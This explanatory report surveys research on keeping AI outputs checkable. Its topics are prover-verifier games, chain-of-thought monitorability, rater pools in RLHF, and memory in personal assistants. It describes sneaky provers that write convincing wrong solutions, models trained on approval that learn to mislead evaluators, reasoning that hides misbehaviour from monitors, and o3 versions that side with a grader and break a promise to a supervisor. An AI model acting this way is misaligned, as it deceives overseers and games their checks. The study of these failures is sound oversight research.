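The helpful prover learns to write more solutions like A, and the sneaky prover more like B. Solution C has the right answer, but in the helpful role it gets less reward than B, a wrong solution that the verifier found fairly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately so that being convincing would count for more than being right.

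They also tried a rule that looks more sensible, in which a solution earns its verifier score if its answer suits the role and −2 if it doesn't. In the helpful role, A would then earn 2.0, C 0.2, and B and D −2. This worked less well, because the sneaky prover did not consistently need longer to fool the verifier in later rounds. The researchers suspect that the two roles had drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn which role had written a solution without learning to find mistakes. In support of this, a very small model could tell the two roles' solutions apart throughout training under the second rule, but did barely better than chance by the last round under the first.

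A verifier that relies on style has learned a private convention with the prover, such as a turn of phrase that marks the honest solutions. It might score well in training and still not help a person who doesn't know the convention.

### What the contractors could check

Under the first rule, the helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round, and contractors became quicker and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, contractors could judge its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the trained model solved far more problems. The verifier in this experiment was trained with about a thousandth of the computation used to train the prover. No person had judged a solution during training.

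Training for a small verifier preserved the clarity of the starting model's solutions, which training on answers alone had destroyed, but it did not make them clearer. It also reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) estimate in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the checkable model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. This difference of 20 percentage points is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when a model also has to be easy to check.

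The results depended heavily on the verifier's size. Training was similar with verifiers from about a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote nonsense. When a problem asked for the age of a girl's father, one solution began with a long passage about introducing useful concepts and concluded that the answer was 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool.

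Kirchner and colleagues suggest a reason for each failure, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings. A verifier can be too weak to check anything. A verifier that closely resembles the prover makes mistakes that the sneaky prover can predict, because the prover would make the same ones.

Fitting a model to a single overseer had opposite effects in the two experiments. The answer-checking program ignored the working, so nothing stopped the working from degenerating. The small verifier had to judge solutions it could not easily have produced itself, and its training examples included wrong solutions written to fool it. The surest way to convince such a verifier is to spell out each step, and people can follow those steps too. The verifier had this effect only because it was weaker than the prover. Fitting a system to one checker therefore does not always make it hard for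 others to evaluate.

The paper is less reassuring about deception. In its main study, contractors judged right and wrong solutions from the helpful prover, whose mistakes were not attempts to deceive. Only an earlier pilot showed people the sneaky prover's work, and Kirchner and colleagues call that pilot potentially flawed. Its ten contractors became worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their results.

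The solutions make this believable. In an early round, the sneaky prover answered a question about unsold lemonade with several paragraphs on the seller's motives and his relatives. Later, it worked through a problem about painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It set out every step clearly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. That raised the number of gallons from three to four, and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. A contractor checking the solution in 45 seconds without a calculator could easily miss the error.

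The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them, and after the first round none could beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a thousandth of the size remained beatable until the fifth round. But these attacks tested the models, and people may have quite different blind spots. There is good evidence that the solutions stayed easy for people to check when nobody was trying to deceive them, but very little evidence of soundness for human checkers. The method also produces a model trained to write convincing errors.

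The sneaky role's contribution is also uncertain. In another version, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles, rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, and trained the next verifier on the results. That verifier became harder to fool, but contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This finding comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that practice against deliberate deception is necessary.

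The method also requires problems with known answers. The researchers trained the verifier on such problems, and they expect the method to be less useful where answers are hard to collect. No set of correct answers exists for an assistant that chooses restaurants.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Some of the legibility tax may arise because the same text has to help the model find the answer and convince a reader that the answer is right. A mathematician does these separately, with pages of scribbles first and a tidy proof afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to tidy the first model's working, and Kim and Lee built one.

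Kim and Lee first trained a solver only to get right answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and writes a version of the solution for the verifier. It plays two roles: the faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator has to argue for a wrong one. They gave the sneaky translator the right answer so that it would not have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

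They also changed the definition of completeness. For Kirchner and colleagues, a complete system has to be right about every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the solutions that are right:

if correct(x, π(x)) = 1, then v(x, π(x)) = 1,

where π is the solver and translator together. This seems a better definition, since a model that gets some problems wrong can still be easy to check on the others.

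On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The gap between the last two rows probably exaggerates the translator's benefit. Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI, and their version of the ordinary game differed from the original in several ways. They also point out that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low score. Letting it reason privately first might have closed much of the gap without a translator.

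The researchers did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They described the later translations as shorter and better structured, and published a few examples.

### Does the translation show how the answer was reached?

One of those examples suggests that it may not. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The trained solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42, and answered 168. By the eighth round of training, the faithful translator gave the 42 and the 126 but left out the addition before writing "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator's version from the same round had the same two steps, then the answer 126.

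The two have identical working but different answers. A reader can easily finish this problem in their head, but the translation has dropped the one step that distinguishes right from wrong. One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that "faithful" has a narrow meaning here. Kim and Lee told the translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward checked only that the final answers matched.

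The reward also gives the translator little incentive to make a doubtful answer look doubtful. When the solver is wrong, a translation that keeps its answer is penalized however convincing it is. But Kim and Lee compared translations in groups of four and rescaled their scores so that none could be more than about 1.7 above its group's average. The penalty is therefore at most about 1.7 for a translation that is more convincing than average, but always 2 for one that is less convincing. The translator does better by being more convincing than average even when the answer is wrong, so the verifier has to catch the error without the translator's help.

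Whether this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. If she only needs to know that a total is right, a complete and checkable proof is enough, even if the solver found the answer another way. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which concerns how the model reasoned.

The distinction is crucial for other questions, such as whether an assistant has a concealed loyalty. Suppose it picks a restaurant because its maker has a deal with the owner, and a translator then explains that the restaurant is nearby, quiet and within budget. Those reasons may all be true and easy to confirm, but they aren't why the assistant chose the restaurant. An auditor who could read the scribbles would learn more from them.

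### Whether reasoning stays readable

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It has become important evidence for developers, who monitor it for signs of bad intentions. Much like OpenAI's baseline, most of these models have also had a lot of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that this kind of training puts no limit on how far the working can move away from human language. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward.) If x is a problem, z a chain of thought and y the right answer, the training maximises the probability

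π(y | x) = Σ over z of π(z | x) π(y | x, z).

The sum covers every possible chain of thought, and all that counts about a chain is its chance of leading to y. Gibberish that leads to the right answer scores as high as a clear derivation. A model that instead learns to imitate worked examples loses points for every departure from their text, and Sullivan and Koller proved that the drift then has a fixed upper limit.

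In the experiments, drift appeared when the model had to learn a task it could not already do, and was weaker when training only drew out an existing skill. Separate runs with the same starting model and problems drifted in different directions, as separately trained Hanabi agents did. A model may therefore be poor at interpreting another model's reasoning even when both started from the same model and trained on the same problems.

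They also proved that limiting drift always limits the reward a model can achieve, which sounds like a proof that a legibility tax is unavoidable. It is weaker than that. They define drift as

LD(π) = E over x of [ D_KL( P_HL(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ],

which measures how badly the model π predicts what people would write, with P_HL standing for human language. What people would write includes their answers as well as their working. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, people choose the right one 80% of the time, and a model's working is indistinguishable from theirs. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is 0.43. If it is right 99.9% of the time, its drift is 0.88. The figure has doubled without a single word of the working changing.

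Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers. They reply that if a model writes the working that usually leads people to a wrong answer, but then gives the right one, the words must have changed meaning. That is plausible for problems that nearly everyone gets wrong, but less so for problems that people often solve. They leave open how much drift a model needs in practice to reach useful accuracy.

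Evidence from real models gives the idea some support. According to Sullivan and Koller, the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, reported that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English. Penalising the switching made the text more readable but lowered performance. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about chains of thought, quotes a stranger example from OpenAI's o3 model: "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions." The commenter thinks o3 wrote this way because nothing gave it a reason to keep writing like a person.

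Reasoning can also look fluent and still be hard for a weaker reader to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how well unfinished reasoning from 12 stronger models helped weaker models complete the task. Across 84,000 chains of thought, the reasoning of the best-performing models was among the least helpful. This measure also predicted how well weak monitors could check mathematical and logical reasoning, but was less predictive for reasoning that depended on facts. A small verifier in the prover-verifier game would have penalised reasoning it couldn't follow, but most training includes no such verifier.

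Readable text may still leave out what a monitor needs. OpenAI's safety report on its Astra model, quoted in the online post *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies two trends that could contribute. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over what their reasoning shows. An earlier OpenAI post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, treated the lack of such control as a safeguard. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening,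 some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* argues that a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too, even if the grader never sees the reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), however, argues that training on checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor.

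Developers could also train for monitorability directly. If they reward reasoning that a monitor approves of, a model may learn to hide things from that monitor, much as models can learn to mislead human raters. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid using a monitor in training. They reward reasoning for how much information it gives about the model's output, so reasoning that would fit any answer gets little reward. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one because training had compressed it, one because the model had learned to evade a monitor, and one because of training on synthetic documents. All three became easier to monitor.

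The reward alone doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, because a private code can also carry plenty of information about the answer. Monitors that weren't used in training improved, which is better evidence that the reasoning is readable. They also became better at predicting unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had degraded.

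## Models tuned to a small group of raters or experts

The small verifier in the prover-verifier game learned from problems with known answers. Most requests to an assistant have no answer key, so developers ask people which of several answers they prefer and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. The overseer is then a group of people with their own tastes and blind spots, and someone outside the group may judge the result differently.

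### From ratings to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the classic example of this method. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers for a version of GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much the contractors would like the answer. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

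The reward model r learns by minimising

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where x is the request, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, and y_l is the other answer. The average covers every pair in a ranking, so nine ranked answers supply 36 comparisons. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one answer leads by 1 point, the reward model expects a rater to prefer it 73% of the time.

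This reward model can represent disagreement only as a small gap between two answers' scores. If 60% of raters strongly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other, it learns a gap of about 0.4. It learns the same gap if all the raters are nearly indifferent and happen to split 60 to 40. The language model then trains on that number, which contains no information about who the 40% were or how strongly they preferred the other answer.

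To train InstructGPT, OpenAI chose contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, wrote their instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to the contractors' preferences and their own, and don't claim that either group was the right one to align it to.

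InstructGPT's contractors had instructions to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The answer looks odd to anyone who hasn't read the instructions, but Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had picked up the contractors' preference for hedging.

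### The best of 100 answers

A simple example can help estimate how much of a measured improvement might come from one rater's taste. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and a rater picks her favourite. Her score for each answer is its true quality plus her private taste. Quality and taste are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose a rater picks her favourite of 100 outputs, and her score for each is its true quality plus her personal taste, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. Her scores then have a variance of 2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so her favourite scores about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Quality and taste contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of that score is true quality, about 1.77. A second rater with unrelated tastes will on average give the same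 output 1.77, half the gain the first rater sees.

If k raters score every answer and the highest average wins, then

winning score ≈ 2.51 × √(1 + 1/k), and

share of that score due to quality = 1 / (1 + 1/k).

Averaging four raters' scores gives a winning answer with a score of about 2.80 and a quality of about 2.24, so an outsider sees 80% of the gain in score. The winning score is lower than it would be with one rater, but the answer is better.

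These formulas assume normal distributions, equal variances and, most importantly, raters with independent tastes. Raters who work for the same company under the same instructions probably share some tastes. Suppose half the variance in each rater's taste is common to the whole pool. A held-out rater, meaning one whose ratings the developer didn't use in training, may come from the same pool and share that half, but an outsider wouldn't.

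| Raters averaged | Gain an outsider sees if tastes are unrelated | Gain a held-out rater from the same pool sees if tastes are half shared | Gain an outsider sees if tastes are half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 92% | 62% |
| 16 | 94% | 98% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Hiring more raters from one pool removes individual quirks but not the pool's shared taste. A developer who checks the result with a held-out rater from that pool will find almost nothing wrong, even though outsiders cannot see a third of the gain.

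The example assumes normal distributions, which is a favorable case because choosing among more answers then raises score and quality in the same proportion. If raters occasionally score an answer far higher than its quality justifies, choosing among more answers will find more of those answers, and the share due to quality will fall.

### Learning the rater instead of the task

In an early study, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used BERT, a small language model of the time, to study three sets of language questions written by paid workers. Telling the model who had written each question improved its accuracy on all three sets, although the improvement on one could have been chance.

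Geva and colleagues then tested the model on questions by writers whose work was not in its training data. In OpenBookQA, a set of about 5,500 science questions from 84 writers, accuracy on questions from groups of five such writers was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random sample of the same size. To check whether some writers had simply set harder questions, they moved a small share of each of the most prolific writers' questions into the training data. In the two smaller datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the earlier errors came more from unfamiliarity with the writer's habits than from a lack of skill. In the largest dataset, with about 400,000 examples from 380 people, these effects mostly disappeared.

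Those workers wrote questions and did not rate answers, but Ouyang and colleagues tested raters directly. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four, and used the models to predict those of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time for the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from, so they kept seven eighths of their advantage over the 50% expected by chance. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, which left little room to do better. A separate set of contractors, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did.

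This result is good evidence that InstructGPT did not merely learn its raters' individual quirks. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model learned tastes the raters share, because OpenAI hired the held-out contractors through the same companies. In the table's terms, the test estimates what a held-out rater from the same pool sees. It also measures accuracy on ordinary answers, whereas training pushes a model towards the unusual answers that score highest.

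### When people approve wrong answers

Raters can share mistakes as well as preferences. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In another, a model wrote a program, and programming students had ten minutes to test it.

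| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled than before, so the students gave up reading them and relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether the answers were correct, the models misled people far less often.

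The researchers had noticed in a pilot that the students usually wrote two or three simple tests, so during training they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. No person rated the programs. The model learned to satisfy this imitation of the students' testing, which was enough to fool the students.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models received none of the story text. When they supplied full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason in writing before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near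 chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the newer model or the written reasoning, which they did not test separately. They also did not repeat the human evaluation.

The original researchers reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because real raters rarely have time to check long sources, and that cutting inputs short is common when computing power is limited. The first point is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model being trained, which could then do little except guess and argue. The story results mainly show what training produces when neither the model nor its overseer can see the facts.

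The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect. They also accept that training on approval can teach models to mislead, and point out that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback, most famously in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

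### Models that follow whoever is grading

A model can win approval by repeating what scored well, without any concept of a rater. But current models have learned a lot about how developers train them, so they could also learn the more general strategy of predicting what the grader rewards and doing that. This is difficult to detect, because such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

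Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the influence of what a grader rewards from the influence of what a developer's leaders want. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders demanded finishing the task at any cost. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete their task only by breaking the promise.

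The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the supposed grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

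The pattern also appeared with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law, but the way they resolved conflicts among those other three changed much less. The evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't apply to the model OpenAI released. The grader in the documents was also a program rather than a group of people.

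If models' tendency to follow their grader carries over to human raters, hiring more raters won't solve the problem. In the best-of-100 example, the raters' tastes didn't change, so a second rater could expose them. But a model that follows its grader would adjust to the second rater too, if it believed she was grading. In some of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, models recognised the conflict as a test and sided with users because they expected the graders to reward it. An outside panel could approve of that behaviour without learning why it occurred. To find out, an auditor has to change what the model believes about its grader, which requires permission to retrain a copy.

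### How far physicians agree

Developers often turn to experts when ordinary raters can't judge the answers. In medicine, this has produced unusually good records of how far the experts agree. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has physicians judge whether an AI system's answer meets a specific criterion, such as advising emergency care when a patient needs it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Only two physicians judged most cases, and physicians approved 77% of the time overall. Two people approving 77% of cases at random would disagree on about 35% of them, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but by less than 77.5% agreement suggests.

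Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few eccentric raters did not cause the disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over those in between. Compared with requests that had no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the patient's request left out context or was ambiguous, but no higher when medicine had no settled answer. Better-written test cases should therefore reduce disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

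Physicians agree more when they judge only whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), pairs of physicians from a panel of ten agreed on 84% of answers. Their average kappa was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement can be much worse on matters of judgment. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Depending on what they were rating, their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from the responses rather than the raters. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response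 can do the most damage.

In the best-of-100 example, this reliability would be 0.5. If the psychiatrists' figures describe a single rater's scores, the same formula implies that a developer would need to average the scores of about 10 psychiatrists at the upper end of the range, and about 42 at the lower end, before an outsider saw 80% of the gain. Jafari and colleagues think that even this would miss the point. In interviews, one psychiatrist prioritized immediate safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third paid most attention to culture. Averaging enough psychiatrists' scores would give a stable number, but that number would depend on how many of each kind the developer had hired. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each philosophy is, but their differences show that shared training and a shared guide don't guarantee agreement.

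An outsider without medical training, such as an insurer deciding whether to cover a clinic's AI assistant, can't tell if a dose is right. But it can calculate how often the physicians on the rating panel agreed, if it has their separate ratings. It can also check plain features, such as whether an answer tells the patient when to go to hospital. To tell whether the physicians were all wrong, it needs evidence from outside the panel, such as what happened to patients.

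The insurer might instead use an AI judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight models with physicians on five clinical tasks. On some tasks, the best models agreed with physicians at least as closely as the physicians agreed with one another, but no model did so on all five. Three leading models also gave different scores to the same answers under the same criteria. Newer models may do better, but the insurer would still need a sample of physicians' ratings for its own task to find out.

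### What a label leaves out

Even a physician who has the complete set of ratings may be unable to tell why the raters chose as they did. Suppose someone asks an assistant about taking another painkiller, and a rater prefers an answer that states the daily limit to one that recommends calling a pharmacist. She may value helpfulness over caution, or think there is no danger in this case. She may have missed a warning sign in the question, or just like short answers. Raters with any of these reasons would give the same label here, but they would disagree if the next question were about sleeping pills.

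Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that this is unavoidable when developers train models to follow general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Somebody has to decide how the principles apply to each case, and those judgments "cannot be recovered from the labels alone". Razeghi draws on Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* distinguish comparisons where the principles all favour the same answer, comparisons where they conflict, and comparisons where none of them favours either answer. Razeghi reports that the last two kinds made up a large part of the data Buyl and colleagues studied, and that annotators sometimes went against the principles even when the principles agreed.

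A single label doesn't show how a rater weighed competing principles, but a large collection of labels can show a group's rough priorities. If an auditor knows which answer each principle favours, she can count how often raters chose helpfulness over caution when the two conflicted. Buyl and colleagues propose measures of this kind. The counts don't show what reason a rater had in a given case, or whether the choice was an oversight.

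Razeghi also warns that stored comparisons contain answers chosen in advance, while users see whatever the trained model writes. If R_model and R_stored are the average harm from each set of answers, then

| R_model − R_stored | ≤ 2 × L × TV,

where L is the greatest harm one answer can do, and TV runs from 0, when the model's answers have the same distribution as the stored ones, to 1, when they never overlap. This is less informative than it looks. Harm per answer lies between 0 and L, so the two averages can never differ by more than L, and the formula adds nothing once TV passes one half. Two models rarely write the same long answer, so TV will often be close to 1. The result leaves room for a large gap without showing that there is one. An auditor has to collect fresh answers from the model to see.

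### Making a group's judgment checkable

Held-out raters are the easiest remedy, since a developer can set aside part of an existing group, as OpenAI did. They expose the quirks of individual raters, but exposing tastes the whole group shares requires raters with a different employer and preferably with instructions the developer didn't write. Geva and colleagues similarly advised having different people produce the training and test data.

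Using several independent panels can improve training as well as testing. In the half-shared example, an outsider saw 62% of the gain when all four raters came from one pool. If two of them came from a second pool with unrelated shared tastes, the outsider would see 73%, for the same number of ratings. *ClinConsensus* (2026) shows that independent panels are feasible in medicine. One group of 90 physicians, most of them still in training, and another of 45 more senior physicians judged the same answers to Chinese medical questions. Agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven. The benchmark's automated judge matched the junior group slightly better (0.844, where 1 is perfect) than the senior one (0.808), a difference that a single panel could not have shown. But panels are independent only to the extent that their members' training and instructions are, and each extra panel takes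 scarce expert time.

Publishing the disagreement between raters takes almost no extra work once the ratings exist. A response that three psychiatrists score 3, 3 and 3 has the same average as one they score 1, 3 and 5, but an insurer should treat the two very differently. Jafari and colleagues released each psychiatrist's ratings separately, and cite a review which found that most major papers on training from human feedback did not report how often raters agreed. This remedy helps outsiders without expertise more than the other three do, because they can count disagreements that they couldn't settle, but it can't reveal an error that every rater made.

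Recorded reasons help show the judgments that labels leave out. Razeghi compares them to a judge's written opinion, which lets others review how the judge used her discretion. The interviews with the psychiatrists were useful in this way because the scores showed only that the three disagreed. But writing reasons slows raters down, and people can invent respectable ones afterwards, much as a translator model can write a tidy proof that omits how the solver found its answer. An auditor can test for this by using a rater's reasons for one set of answers to predict her choices on a new set, then counting how often the predictions are right.

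## Personal assistants that remember their user

Raters shape a model before its release, and all users get the same model. A personal assistant then keeps adjusting to one person, mainly through memory, which is stored information about the user that software feeds back to the model in later conversations. Two people's assistants can therefore behave differently even though both use the same model, and an outsider who knows that model well may still be unable to tell why one assistant chose a particular restaurant.

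Assistants of this kind became mass-market products in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September. It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). OpenAI also launched its rival agents, Dots, in September, for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it extended them to its $20 plan and to much of Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that Dots "learn what matters to you" and get things done the user's way. OpenAI also turned them on by default for its enterprise customers, so many of these assistants will act for people whose employers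 are responsible for the results.

### From a stored note to an answer

When an assistant learns something about its user, the model usually stays the same. The harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, stores the information. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) divides the process into four stages: contents, retrieval, representation and delivery.

Suppose the sales manager once complained that she couldn't hear her client at a restaurant called Harper's, and the harness added a note about it to the memory's contents. Months later she types "usual for Thursday, not the loud one". The harness searches several hundred notes, retrieves the few that seem relevant, and puts them into words. If it writes "The user dislikes Harper's" instead of "The user found Harper's too loud for a client dinner", it also rules out Harper's for a quick lunch. Finally,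 it delivers the text to the model, perhaps in the standing instructions, in a hidden message just before hers, or in a file that the model can open, so the model receives a good deal of text that she never sees.

A change at any stage can affect the booking. If the harness saves the right note but doesn't retrieve it, the manager ends up at Harper's. Products also differ in how they handle each stage, and Hagar cites a survey that found at least 35 approaches to agent memory.

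Users often don't choose what goes into the memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries from participants' ChatGPT memories and traced only 84 of them (4%) to a request to save something. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some requests, but probably not enough to account for most of the other entries. The manager may therefore not know that the note about Harper's exists.

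An auditor who opens a new account gets the same harness with an empty memory. Whenever the manager's assistant would have retrieved a note, the auditor's copy sends the model different text, so its answer is weak evidence of what the manager's assistant would do. The model may also differ, because OpenAI now routes different Dots tasks to different models, as Forlini reports. These differences can arise even if nobody hides anything from the auditor.

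### What one sentence of memory can do

Hagar measured the effect of that context with a system called TRACE. It runs on Pi, an open-source harness whose instructions, tools and memory a researcher can read and replace. Six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, answered five questions about the US midterm elections of November 2026, such as which party would win the Senate and whether fraud was likely to play a role.

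For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles, in an order that changed between repetitions. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist publishers and three from right-leaning publishers. The tenth promoted a false claim or a conspiracy theory. The models could read any of the articles.

Hagar compared nine memories, each one or two sentences long, with a no-memory control. Three named a publisher the user liked to read, two gave the user's political party and two gave the user's occupation. One described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. The last was a placebo about a houseplant on the user's desk. Each model answered each question ten times under each of the ten conditions, for 6 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 3,000 trials.

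To measure political balance, Hagar took the first three articles cited and calculated

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / articles counted.

The balance is 0 for one left-leaning article, one right-leaning article and one from the centre. Replacing the left-leaning article with a second right-leaning one raises it to 2/3.

| Memory | Outcome | Average change from no memory | 95% interval |
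|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Republican | Balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
| Democrat | Balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
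| Distrusts mainstream media | Balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

The publisher effect was large and nearly universal, but it differed between the two companies' models. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles anyway, so a favourite publisher mostly moved up the list. OpenAI's models cited about three, so the memory often made them cite a publisher they would otherwise have left out. With GPT-6 Astra, the preferred right-leaning publisher appeared among the first three citations in 78% of answers, up from 24%.

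The user may want her assistant to use a stored note when it chooses sources. But when she forwards the answer to a colleague, the colleague sees three sources and cannot tell that the note helped choose them.

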